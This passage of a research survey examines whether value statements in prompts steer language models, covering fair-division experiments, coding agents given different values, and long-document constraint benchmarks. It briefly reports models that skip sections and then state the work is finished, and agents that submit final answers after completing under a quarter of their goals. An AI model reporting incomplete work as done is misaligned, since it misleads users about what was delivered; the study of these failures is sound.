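
The equal outcome leaves good 2 undistributed, although Ben values it at 40, and gives both people less than maximin does. Ana is also envious, since she would rather have Ben's good 1 than her own good 3. Throwing away all three goods would be perfectly equal too, at 0 each. No allocation of all three goods is envy-free, so the envy-free outcome in the table leaves good 3 unused.

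A user who states "justice and equality" as axioms may therefore have stated two conflicting principles. If justice means Rawls's maximin, it selects payoffs of 45 and 65, whereas equality of payoffs selects 35 and 35. The same conflict would arise in the town plan if the north side could have a clinic this year but the south side could not have one for three years. Strict equality might then keep the north waiting without helping the south.

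### Generating a fair outcome

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 questionnaire. They asked each model 100 times per problem to determine the fairest allocation. People proposed an equitable outcome in 30.7% of their answers, compared with 6.5% to 8.5% for the models. The models were closer to people on envy-freeness, proposing an envy-free outcome in 25.8% to 51.1% of their answers, compared with 43.8% for people.

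These totals exaggerate how much the models favoured envy-freeness over equality. Most of the problems have several envy-free allocations but often only one equitable one, so a model is more likely to choose an envy-free allocation by chance. Equality also usually required some waste, but one problem had an equal solution that used everything. Three people had to share three goods and 5 units of money. If each person received a suitable good, their payoffs were 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person raised the 40 to 45. People found this solution in 55% of their answers, GPT-4o in 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never found it. A planner faces similar tasks, such as deciding whether to give a district that gets no new school a larger share of the bus budget.

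When the prompt asked only for "an allocation" or for the "most desirable" one, all four models tended to choose the allocation with the largest total. They did so significantly less often when asked for a "fair" allocation. Instead, they mostly shifted toward envy-free allocations, and seldom toward equal payoffs. This comparison comes close to testing a prompt with and without a value statement.

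Hosseini and Khanna then named the principle they wanted. In one version, they gave the model a persona that cares about, for example, minimising inequality, which resembles a value statement. In another, they gave it an explicit objective, to return an allocation that meets the principle's definition, which is closer to a checkable constraint. The table gives the percentage of answers that met each principle, averaged over four problems per principle.

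| Model | Equal payoffs: persona / objective | Maximin: persona / objective | Largest total: persona / objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5 / 17.3 | 37.3 / 48.3 | 67.3 / 47.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 / 5.0 | 30.8 / 61.8 | 99.8 / 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.5 / 1.0 | 15.8 / 27.0 | 64.8 / 70.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 12.3 | 68.0 / 63.0 |

For maximin, the explicit objective did better than the other version in every model, and it doubled the rate in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hosseini and Khanna see little difference between the two versions, which is true of equal payoffs, where both mostly failed. Stating a goal can evidently work better than stating a value, at least when the goal has an exact definition.

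The models followed the principle of the largest total far more often than the principle of equality. In three of the four problems only one allocation gave the largest total, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The models' explanations suggest that it arose because they tended to hand out the goods one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly. That procedure finds the largest total but seldom an equal outcome, which depends on how all the bundles compare. A town plan written chapter by chapter is prone to the same mistake, because choosing the best site for each facility separately may make the town very unequal.

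### Selecting a fair outcome

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models five problems, each with four or five finished allocations, and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60% of its answers to each problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of its answers to four of the five problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B almost never chose it.

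A second menu contained only unequal allocations, with gaps of 20 to 72 between the best-off and the worst-off person. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 73%. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the largest gap in 93% and Llama 3 70B in 73%. The allocation with the largest gap also had by far the largest total.

To generate an allocation of four goods among three people, a model has to search 4⁴ = 256 possibilities, because each good can go to any of the three or to nobody. A menu reduces these to a handful and shows the payoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently recognised equality as fair but often could not construct an equal outcome. Search was not the only problem for the other two models, because they passed over the equal option even when it was on the menu.

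A model that writes an unequal long plan may have ignored the value statement, or it may have aimed at equality and failed to work out what equality required. These failures would need different remedies. Drafting several budgets and then choosing among them could help a model that recognises fair outcomes, but not one that consistently chooses the largest total.

Worked examples in the prompt helped only sometimes. When the researchers showed how to list the fair and efficient allocations in a sample problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the perfectly equal allocation in 44% of its answers to one test problem and GPT-4o in 28%. On another problem, they found it in 0% and 3%. Irrelevant details could have a larger effect than worked examples. With a fixed answer format, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same allocation in 99 of 100 answers to one problem, but in only 7 after the researchers changed the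 order of the goods.

These results are for models from 2024. Newer models that reason at length before answering can search a few hundred possibilities much more reliably, so they may well fail less often to construct equal outcomes. Better search would not determine which meaning of fairness a model applies, however.

### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on that point, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model plays one of four pirates who have divided ten pieces of treasure, and judges its own share. In one case, the treasure is worth $236 to the model and its share is worth $73. The share is *proportional* because it is more than a quarter of the total. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had judged the same cases.

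The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, applied much stricter standards than people. It accepted every envy-free allocation, compared with 81% for people, but only 47% of the proportional ones, compared with 66%. When shares fell short of a quarter but would have reached it with one more item, people accepted 48% of them and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted fewer than 1%. Exact fairness is often impossible with goods that can't be split, so a model with such standards might reject compromises that the people involved would accept.

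The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked whether the share was acceptable, people approved of 73% of the allocations. When asked whether they would like to keep their share or swap with another pirate, they kept it in only 31% of cases. Several smaller models followed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose instead, from 25% to 46%, and GPT-5.6-Terra's hardly changed, from 30% to 26%.

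Models can give stable answers for different reasons. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models they tested. When asked about acceptability, the models usually applied proportionality or envy-freeness if they could see everyone's share. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the allocation was envy-free. If the same holds for planning, a model could apply different ideas of fairness when asked to "approve or reject this budget" than when asked to "improve this budget", even with the same opening statement.

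Han and colleagues also added a sentence resembling a value statement to some prompts: "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others." Other prompts described a selfish person instead, and neither description had a consistent effect. The generous persona tended to raise acceptance of some modest shares, but in two Gemini models it lowered acceptance of some shares that met stricter standards of fairness. It therefore did not always shift judgements toward the value it named. However, judging a share in the first person is a different task from planning for others, and generosity is not the same as equality.

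### Justice as a default

Some models favour justice even when the prompt does not mention it. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, wrote 208 medical cases in which two defensible actions serve different values, such as justice and the patient's own wishes. The text never names the values, and the model may answer only A or B. The 11 models tested chose the action that served justice in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it. Every model chose justice at a higher rate than any other value.

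Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity (correcting for disadvantage), equality and overall benefit. Equality made up the largest share of the models' choices for justice. They conclude that models prefer equal distribution to giving more to those who need more. In the town plan, this preference could mean the same clinic hours in every district, regardless of need.

However, they define equality in terms of whether a therapy that costs, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it consumes a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that refuses to fund such a therapy may be applying equality or simply saving money, and we can't tell which from the letter it chooses.

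Zhao and colleagues also report that the odds of the GPT models choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high in cases decided by an individual as in cases decided by a committee. But the cases also differed in which values they offered. Of these models' 357 answers to cases that offered justice, 324 concerned committees and only 6 concerned individuals. The models therefore probably had to choose between autonomy and justice much more often in the committee cases, and they usually chose justice. Isolating the effect of the decision-maker would require changing only the decision-maker in each case.

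A default of this kind makes the effect of "justice" in a prompt hard to detect, as the high baseline for universalism did in the steering experiment. The statement might still change which kind of justice the model applies, but a test would have to score need, equity and equality separately to detect that change.

### Assigning a theory of justice

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gave models much fuller guidance than a single sentence. Two agents, built on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, had to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or Rawls's theory. The other received no framework or, in some runs, a prompt telling it to discriminate. The agents debated for three rounds, then each proposed a final allocation. The researchers repeated this for 50 groups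 of patients.

They calculated the share of each patient's medical needs that the allocation met, then measured inequality in these shares with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. When the opponent had no framework, the egalitarian agent's proposals had a Gini coefficient of 0.264. The agent with an ethics of care, which stresses vulnerability and relationships, made considerably more equal proposals, with a coefficient of 0.131. The agent with a prioritarian framework, which gives extra weight to the disadvantaged, made the second most equal proposals, with 0.227.

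Other principles show the same mismatch. The Rawlsian agent met at least 67% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, but the prioritarian agent met 74%. The prioritarian agent also achieved higher expected survival, the utilitarian measure, than the utilitarian agent. The frameworks clearly affected the allocations, but agents did not reliably perform best by their own framework's standard.

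Chaki and colleagues attribute this to a built-in leaning in the models toward prioritarian ideas. The failures that Hosseini and Khanna observed suggest that the egalitarian agent may instead have aimed at equality without finding an equal allocation. The measure is also crude. It counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so an agent that gave each patient enough could score worse than one that gave everybody a little. The agent may also have made concessions to its opponent in the debate. Even so, the result suggests that a long text about equality can change a plan without making it more equal, so the theory at the top of a prompt is not a reliable guide to the plan that follows.

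### From single decisions to a plan

Most of these experiments test a value under favourable conditions. The model reads about the value shortly before answering, and the allocation problems state how much each person values each good. A model writing a town plan has no such figures, so it has to estimate who would benefit from a clinic or a bus route, and its estimates may differ between chapters.

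A plan can also balance one decision against another. Suppose the north side values a clinic at 40 and a library at 60, while the south side values the clinic at 60 and the library at 40. If they share both buildings equally, each side gets 50. If the south gets the clinic and the north gets the library, each gets 60. A test of the health chapter alone would score the second plan as completely unequal, although it is just as equal overall and better for both sides.

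Short tests also don't show whether a model interprets a value the same way throughout a plan. Suppose a model chooses the equal option in 60% of separate answers. If it made ten decisions in a plan independently, it would choose the equal option all ten times in only about 0.6% of plans (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). If it instead settled on an interpretation in the first chapter and kept to it, it would do so in 60% of plans. Both kinds of model would get the same results in a short test, because each question starts with an empty context.

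## Long experiments: coding agents given different value statements

Experiments with coding agents can show whether a value statement still affects decisions after hours of work. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, write programs and run them. Each decision becomes part of the code the agent builds on later.

Liang and colleagues gave coding agents different value statements and compared the resulting programs. They ran each of six tasks ten times under each of six conditions, for a total of 360 runs.

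### How a run works

Each run starts with a folder that contains a description of the task, a scoring program and a simple first version of the *solver*, the program that the agent has to improve. An instruction file contains the value statement, some safety rules and a procedure for the work. The following steps then repeat 15 times:

1. The software resets the folder to the last version that the agent saved and restores the original instruction file.
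2. A new session of Claude Opus 5 begins, with no memory of earlier sessions. The agent reads the instructions and its log of recent sessions.
3. The agent chooses the one change that most advances its values.
4. It makes the change and checks the result with the scoring program.
5. It records in the log what it changed, why, and what part its values played, then saves its work.

A session can last up to 30 minutes, after which the software stops it and discards unsaved work. After the run, a separate program tests every saved solver on *held-out* data, which the agent never saw. The main result is the last solver's held-out score.

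Two of the tasks are games, 2048 and a version of Tetris with only S- and Z-shaped pieces. In ALE-Bench, the solver draws a polygon that should enclose many mackerel and few sardines. In Circle Packing, it fits circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In Entity Matching, it decides whether two records describe the same product, and in Symbolic Regression, it finds formulas that fit data.

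### The value statements

Four of the conditions use Schwartz's four groups of values. Liang and colleagues drafted the statements with a language model from Schwartz's descriptions and revised them by hand. Each statement has three bullet points and 133 to 137 words, and the placebo has 132 words.

| Condition | Main content of the text |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Pursue several approaches at once, prefer a rewrite or a new algorithm to a small adjustment, and treat nothing as finished. |
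| Conservation | Take the smallest and best-verified step, reuse proven methods, and stop when the problem is solved. |
| Self-enhancement | Raise the measured score and beat the record that others have set. |
| Self-transcendence | Write code that a person can follow, use one rule for every case, serve everyone the work reaches, and take no more than a fair share of a shared machine or budget. |
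| Placebo | Enjoy late afternoon light, birdsong and winter coastlines. |
| No values | The agent has no inherent values. |

### Cliff's delta and the pooled results

To compare a value statement with the control, Liang and colleagues use *Cliff's delta*, written δ. They pair every run that had the statement with every control run and count which of the two scored higher:

δ = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs.

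Comparing ten runs of one kind with ten of another gives 100 pairs, so a δ of +0.60 means 80 wins and 20 losses if there are no ties. On ALE-Bench, every openness run beat every conservation run, which gives the maximum δ of +1.

Delta counts wins but ignores their size. The *p* value tests the difference between the average scores, using the permutation test described earlier with 10,000 shuffles. The two measures can therefore disagree. In Symbolic Regression, self-transcendence had a δ of +0.36 against the control, which corresponds to winning 68% of the pairs, but its losses were larger than its wins, and it had the lowest average score of all six conditions.

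For the pooled results, the researchers first put the scores of all tasks on a common scale.

| Condition, compared with no values | δ over all tasks | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

An openness run beat a no-values run about 69% of the time, while a conservation run did so a little over a third of the time. A statement of about 135 words improved the agents' performance when it expressed openness and worsened it when it expressed the opposite value, conservation.

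The evidence for an overall effect of self-transcendence is much weaker. The *p* values are not adjusted for the five comparisons. A simple adjustment would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which openness and conservation still meet but self-transcendence does not. The average δ for self-transcendence over the six separate tasks is also only −0.08, half the pooled figure.

The placebo had little effect overall, so the length of the text can't explain the results for openness and conservation. In Game 2048, however, agents given the placebo text about birdsong scored significantly lower than agents given no values (103,561 points against 126,177). Irrelevant text may distract agents, or this may be luck, since one or two of the 30 single-task comparisons should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Either way, comparison with the placebo is the fairest test of a value's content. The gains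 from openness on ALE-Bench and Circle Packing remain significant in that comparison, as does the loss from conservation on ALE-Bench.

### Self-transcendence on different tasks

Self-transcendence is the closest of the four statements to "justice and equality". Its small pooled effect hides large effects in opposite directions.

| Task | δ against no values (*p*) | δ against placebo (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
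| Circle Packing | +0.56 (0.030) | +0.48 (0.053) |
| Symbolic Regression | +0.36 (0.542) | +0.28 (0.527) |
| ALE-Bench | +0.30 (0.277) | +0.18 (0.369) |
| SZ-Tetris | −0.16 (0.273) | −0.10 (0.313) |
| Entity Matching | −0.64 (0.074) | −0.64 (0.041) |
| Game 2048 | −0.88 (below 0.001) | −0.50 (0.069) |

In Game 2048, agents with this statement averaged 78,627 points, 38% less than the control. Part of that loss may not come from the value itself, because the placebo also lowered the score.

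The statement's effect may vary so much because the agents applied particular phrases in it to particular problems, which helped with some problems and not others. "One rule for every case" is good advice in Circle Packing, where the solver has to handle numbers of circles that the agent never practised on. In Game 2048, the solver has one second of computing time per game, and an agent that tries to take no more than its share of a machine might leave some of that second unused. Liang and colleagues did not test these explanations.

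### What the agents built

Scores measure only how well a solver worked. The code also records the agent's decisions, so it is better evidence of whether a value statement changed more than the quality of the result.

On ALE-Bench, solvers averaged 1,771 lines of code under openness, 949 with no values (the control) and 395 under conservation. Openness produced longer and more complex solvers than the control on every task. Conservation produced shorter ones, though by only one line in Entity Matching. Self-transcendence produced shorter solvers than the control on five of the six tasks.

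The agents also chose different algorithms. In ALE-Bench, a solver can draw the polygon by dividing the sea into columns and choosing a stretch of each, or more flexibly by searching through connected areas of any shape. All the final conservation solvers used columns, all the final openness solvers used the flexible search, and the other conditions produced a mixture. In Circle Packing, most solvers improved a given arrangement of circles in a similar way but found their starting arrangements differently. Most openness solvers bred or combined a population of candidates, which no final conservation solver did.

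Language models did part of this analysis by reading the code and logs, identifying the methods, and rating how easy the programs would be to maintain. The openness statement produced the best scores, but the programs from its solvers got lower maintainability ratings on average, which the scores did not include.

Some of these results are close to ordinary instruction following. An openness agent that replaces its algorithm is doing what the text almost explicitly recommends. But the text does not mention polygons or populations of candidates, so the agent still had to work out how the general advice applied to the task. A model that reads "justice and equality" has to work out how those words apply to clinics and bus fares, with much less guidance.

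Liang and colleagues also checked whether the differences grew over successive sessions. They described each solver by two dozen measurements, such as its number of functions and its depth of nesting. For each solver, they then found the five most similar solvers for the same task and calculated what share came from the same condition. With ten solvers from each of six conditions, chance would give about 15%. On ALE-Bench, the share was 20% after the first session, 25% after the eighth and 33% after the fifteenth. Averaged over the six tasks, it rose from 22% to 26% and then 28%.

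So the value statements still made a difference at the end of the run. But most of the growth in the average share reflected the length of the code, and after adjusting for length, the share rose only from 20% to 22%. In SZ-Tetris, it did not rise even without the adjustment. The agents also adopted most of their new methods early in the run, so they had already made many of the largest decisions before the later sessions.

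### Freedom to choose

A value statement can only affect decisions that the task leaves open. Liang and colleagues tested this with a second version of Game 2048. In the main version, the agent could rewrite the whole solver. In the second, it could not change the engine that searches for good moves, only settings such as search depth and the weights for judging a position.

The researchers measured the spread between conditions as the gap between the highest and lowest average final scores, divided by the standard deviation of all final scores. This spread was 1.81 with the editable solver and 0.70 with the fixed engine. Even if the statements had no effect, six groups of ten runs would have an average spread of about 0.8 by chance, so the fixed-engine result provides no evidence that values affected the score.

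This comparison covers only one game, and scores in the fixed version hardly improved during the run, so the agents may have had little left to gain. Still, the result fits the idea that values matter most where a request leaves room for choice. If the user has already fixed the clinic's site and the tax rate in the town plan, "justice and equality" can change little besides the wording of those chapters, but it could affect where the clinic goes if the model chooses the site.

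Even when agents are free to choose what they do, their starting instructions may not have a clear effect. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Claude Code agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world. For five of them, the researchers removed a file describing the agent's persona and cut the system prompt to a few words. These five took up about the same range of activities as the agents with the file, with no clear difference between the groups. The sample is small and the measure is coarse, since two agents can do the same things in very different ways. Still, the model and its surroundings may have determined most of what the agents did.

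The effect can also depend on which value the prompt names. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn resources to survive and could give to or attack one another. Each agent's daily information included its assigned value. Prompts that removed benevolence made the population collapse, and prompts that emphasised power kept it small, while conformity made almost no difference. Interaction among the agents may have magnified small differences in behaviour, so a value's effect on a single model writing a plan could be much smaller.

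### Rewordings, self-edited values and weaker models

Liang and colleagues ran several follow-ups on ALE-Bench. They rewrote the openness and conservation statements as duties ("You MUST"), as outcomes to maximise and as character traits. In another test, they let the agents edit their own values after every session. They also gave the original statements to a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet. The table shows the average final scores. For comparison, Opus with fixed instructions and no values averaged 550,220.

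| Version | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| Written as duties | 559,659 | 478,644 |
| Written as outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 |
| Written as character | 566,676 | 519,751 |
| Edited by the agent | 557,242 | 536,851 |
| Original, on Claude Sonnet | 478,869 | 393,062 |

Every openness version did better than the no-values control on Opus, and every conservation version did worse, so rewording did not change the direction of the effect. It did change the size. Writing openness as duties or as outcomes lowered its score by more than 10,000 points, about half of its advantage over the control, and both drops were significant. Every rewrite was also longer than the original, so the cause may be length as well as framing. Forceful language did not make openness work better, which is a reason to doubt that calling justice and equality "axioms" adds much.

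When the agents could edit their value statements, the gap between the best and worst of the six conditions shrank to a third of its size. The statements grew to several times their original length, and advice about the task, drawing polygons, largely replaced the general values. Something similar could happen if a model restates "equality" in its own words at the start of each chapter, since each restatement could shift the word's meaning toward what the plan already does.

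Another follow-up used value statements that an AI research agent had distilled from papers on AI and on self-improvement. The statements contained sensible principles, such as measuring results before trusting them, but agents given them did no better on ALE-Bench or Game 2048 than agents given no values. Liang and colleagues describe these statements as often cautious, perhaps because combining many papers favours the safest and most common insights.

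On Claude Sonnet, openness still outperformed conservation. On Claude Haiku, the weakest of the three models, the two averages were close, and neither condition improved much over the 15 sessions. A statement favouring bold new algorithms can't help if the model is unable to get them to work. The allocation experiments suggested a similar limit, since some models recognised an equal division on a menu but could not construct one.

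### Agents told to be fair

None of the six tasks measures fairness, and Liang and colleagues caution that a higher score doesn't make an agent fair. The self-transcendence agents might have written solvers that served people better in ways the scores didn't measure.

One part of their statement, the request to take no more than a fair share of a machine or budget, can be roughly checked. Their runs cost an average of $26.65 in model fees, compared with $25.95 for the no-values control, and they used the scoring program more often than the control on five of the six tasks. These figures show no restraint in using resources. However, the agents had no visible neighbours to share with, and the instructions did not define their share.

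In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) directly measured the fairness of programs that two agents, AIDE and MLZero, built to recognise skin cancer in photographs. The agents received four versions of the request. The first did not mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone". The third also defined the goal as a small gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, and the fourth suggested methods for achieving it. Each agent worked on each version seven times, with up to 20 steps per run.

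When AIDE was given the general request to be fair, none of its programs used the information about skin tone or measured fairness, just as when the request did not mention fairness. With the defined goal, three of the seven programs tried to improve fairness, and with the suggested methods all seven did. MLZero responded to the general request by giving extra weight to the rarer diagnosis. This is close to superficial application, because the step was added in the name of fairness but did not address unfairness between skin tones.

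Even the programs that used suitable methods were no fairer. For the darkest skin, their results were often close to guessing, and giving those patients' photographs more weight did not fix this. A program written by experts did much better on the same training data, so a fairer result was possible. The study is exploratory and used older models, mainly GPT-4.1, so a current agent might well do better. But it distinguishes whether a model turns a stated value into a decision from whether that decision works, and a value statement needs both to have its intended effect.

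An instruction to avoid bias changes a model's code much more when it names the attributes to leave out. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had models write programs that predict matters such as creditworthiness, and counted how often the programs used sensitive attributes such as race, sex or age. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 89.1% without any instruction on bias and 85.7% with a general instruction to avoid it. Prohibiting sensitive attributes lowered the rate to 57.1%, and listing the attributes to leave out lowered it to 4.2%. For Gemma 3 27B, the general instruction raised the rate from 71.2% to 82.9%, while the list lowered it to 9.3%. The models wrote each program in a single short reply, so the general instruction's failure can't be explained by its influence fading over a long output.

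These two studies also require opposite decisions about using attributes such as race or skin tone, and the instruction "be fair" does not specify which to make. Bui and colleagues count a program as a risk if it uses race at all, whereas the agents that Richter and colleagues tested had to use skin tone to check how well they served each group.

### From coding runs to a plan

The agents in the main experiment had two kinds of support that a single opening statement lacks. The software restored the value statement at the start of every session, so the agent never had to follow it through hours of accumulated text. The procedure also told the agent to choose the change that most advanced its values and to explain their role in the log. A model writing a forty-page plan reads "justice and equality" once, and nothing prompts it to consider those values when it writes about the flood wall.

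Liang and colleagues did not remove either the restored value text or the inherited code, so their results can't show how much of the effect depends on them. Restoring the text probably matters. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), repeating a financial agent's mandate over 200 steps changed its behaviour about ten times as much as repeating irrelevant text. One could test the code's role by giving a coding agent the values in its first session only. If its later solvers still differed from the control's, the inherited code would be preserving the effect, as a detailed outline might in a plan.

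*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model can show different values when it acts as an agent than when it answers multiple-choice questions. The software around the model shifted its values further. A result from Claude Code may therefore not hold for a model writing prose in a chat window.

Stated values may have more influence on a town plan than on a coding agent's work. A coding agent gets a score after each change, which pulls agents with different values toward the same goal, and a town plan has no such score. Justice and equality also mostly agree with what current models already favour. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that agents broke an instruction more often over 12 tasks mainly when it went against values they held strongly, such as security, and when they were under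 pressure to break it, so a model is less likely to abandon equality. But without a score, the model also gets no sign that a chapter has failed to serve the value.

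## Long documents: constraint-following tests and generated plans

Tests of long single outputs resemble the town plan more than coding runs do, because the model gets its instructions only once. Most of these tests use checkable constraints, such as requiring a keyword in chapter 37.

### Long work by models of 2026

The forty-page town plan needs about 25,000 tokens and now fits easily into one reply, since commercial services offer output limits of 128,000 tokens or more, according to *SnowballCost* (2026). Newer models also write much longer texts. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), several models wrote long texts in parts, and GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, eleven times as long as GPT-4o mini's.

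But even recent models leave a lot out of their plans. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and asked for a mission analysis, the brief in which planners define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts had written 1,257 specific requirements for ten such crises, and an LLM judge checked every brief against them. Style and formatting did not count toward the score. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

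The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document contained the answer, 49% when they had to combine several documents, and 33% when they had to infer the answer. Applying "justice and equality" to a town plan mostly requires inference, because no document in the request specifies who should get the clinic.

At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements (the researchers' method left 28% unclassified). Similarly, a town plan with no unjust sentences could still neglect equality if its drainage chapter never considers who will pay for the flood wall. The briefs were limited to 3,000 words, so an instruction losing influence over tens of thousands of tokens can't explain these omissions.

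Recent models also stop too early on some long tasks. In *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), five models used software tools to carry out business workflows of increasing size. The share of goals they completed fell from 90% in the smallest workflows to 47% in the largest. In the largest workflows, 54% of the failed runs that ended with a submitted final answer had completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of the permitted tool calls. In the smallest workflows, the figure was 2.4%. These agents were processing orders and schedules, so the same models may not cut a written plan short.

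### Three ways to miss an instruction

Suppose a user asks for the word "tenants" in chapter 12 of a long document. The model might stop at chapter 9, skip from chapter 11 to chapter 13, or write a complete chapter 12 without the word. Only the third failure resembles neglecting a stated value, because the model wrote the chapter but disregarded the instruction. A benchmark that counts all three as the same failure therefore overstates how often models ignore instructions.

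The 600 requests in *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tie constraints to parts of a reply, such as a keyword in the "Highlights" part of an executive summary. The checking program first looks for the required part, and if it is missing, all the constraints inside it fail. A plain search for the keyword would pass a report that mentions it somewhere else and has no "Highlights" part.

The replies were short, but even strong models often broke at least one constraint. GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 54% of its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 43%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 87% of cases when all the constraints applied to the whole reply, but in only 49% when some applied to parts of it. Gemini 3 Flash tended to get the structure wrong, which made all the constraints inside it fail, while DeepSeek-R1 and three other models more often broke individual constraints. An instruction about one chapter can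 therefore be hard to follow for reasons other than length.

### VOLTBench

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested such instructions in much longer documents. Its benchmark, VOLTBench, consists of requests for documents with 5 to 500 sections, such as a novel in chapters, a diary with an entry for each day or a skyscraper described floor by floor. Other requests are for structured material, such as a library of Python functions. The longest requests are for about 100,000 words.

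The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The table shows the average output when models were asked for 100 sections and about 20,000 words, somewhat more than in the town plan.

| Model | Sections written | Words written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 176 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1,198 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 959 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 445 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 1,854 |
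| LongWriter-8B | 45 | 6,320 |

He and colleagues ran each prompt five times and measured the variation in length by dividing the standard deviation by the average. For LongWriter-8B, a model trained to write long texts, this gives 2,866/6,320, or 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lengths varied by only 2%, because it stopped after two sections every time. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore no sign of success, since five versions of a town plan could all put the clinic in the same place and all end before the budget.

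In another set of requests, randomly chosen sections had to meet a constraint of one of three kinds:

- the first word of the section begins with a given letter
- the section contains a given keyword
- the section follows a given theme

The number of constrained sections rose with the length of the document, from 1 in the shortest to 100 in the longest. Most models followed the constraints in documents of up to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of successes stopped growing. In the 500-section task, no model met the constraints in more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 met fewer constraints in that task than in the 200-section task, although it had more constrained sections. LongWriter-8B failed on the constraints at every length, so a model can produce long text without following instructions about the content.

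Many documents were also incomplete. Models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections, and none completed a longer request as instructed. Some stopped after 10 of 40 sections with a polite closing remark. Others skipped sections. Qwen2.5-7B wrote chapters 1 to 10 and then chapter 40, followed by a statement that the work was finished. Another text was coherent for 18 chapters and then broke down into a long list of phrases such as "greatly esteemed".

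The text that skipped to chapter 40 was supposed to be a diary with 40 daily entries, but the model wrote a fantasy story from the first page. The request for a diary applied to the whole document, as a value statement does, and the model disregarded it from the start. An unfair last chapter is therefore not enough to show that a value statement lost its influence along the way, because the first chapter may have been just as unfair.

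He and colleagues also tracked two small Qwen models' attention to the prompt's constraints during generation. Attention peaked at the start of each new section. In the smaller model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually high peak came just before the jump to the last section. He and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations, and a high attention weight doesn't guarantee that the prompt influences the text. But if attention to a value statement also peaks at chapter openings, a plan with many clearly marked chapters might give the statement more chances to take effect than one continuous essay.

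### Missing sections and ignored constraints

The result of 40 out of 100 appears to combine missing sections with ignored constraints. Let w be the share of constrained sections that the model wrote, and c the share of those that met their constraint. The share of successes is then

s = w × c.

A model that wrote 200 of the 500 sections and followed every constraint it reached would satisfy about 40 of the 100 constraints. So would a model that wrote all 500 sections and ignored 60 constraints. For a value statement, the important quantity is the share of constraints a model follows among those it reaches. Because no model completed the longest requests, that share was probably higher than the success counts suggest.

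*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an older benchmark, LongGenBench (2025), which sets requirements for particular places in answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. In the 16,000-token answers, Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the requested parts but met only 24% of these requirements. This puts c at roughly a quarter for that model, so missing parts can't explain most of the failures. In the 32,000-token answers, the model wrote only 66% of the parts. Across the models in LongGenBench, deviations became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the way through the town plan.

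VOLTBench's longest documents also had the most constraints, so the decline may come from either length or the number of constraints. To separate the two, Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. Each replacement tested a known rule at a known position in the answer. Position and the number of rules each affected accuracy independently. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. A similar limit may have affected the models that had to keep track of 100 constraints.

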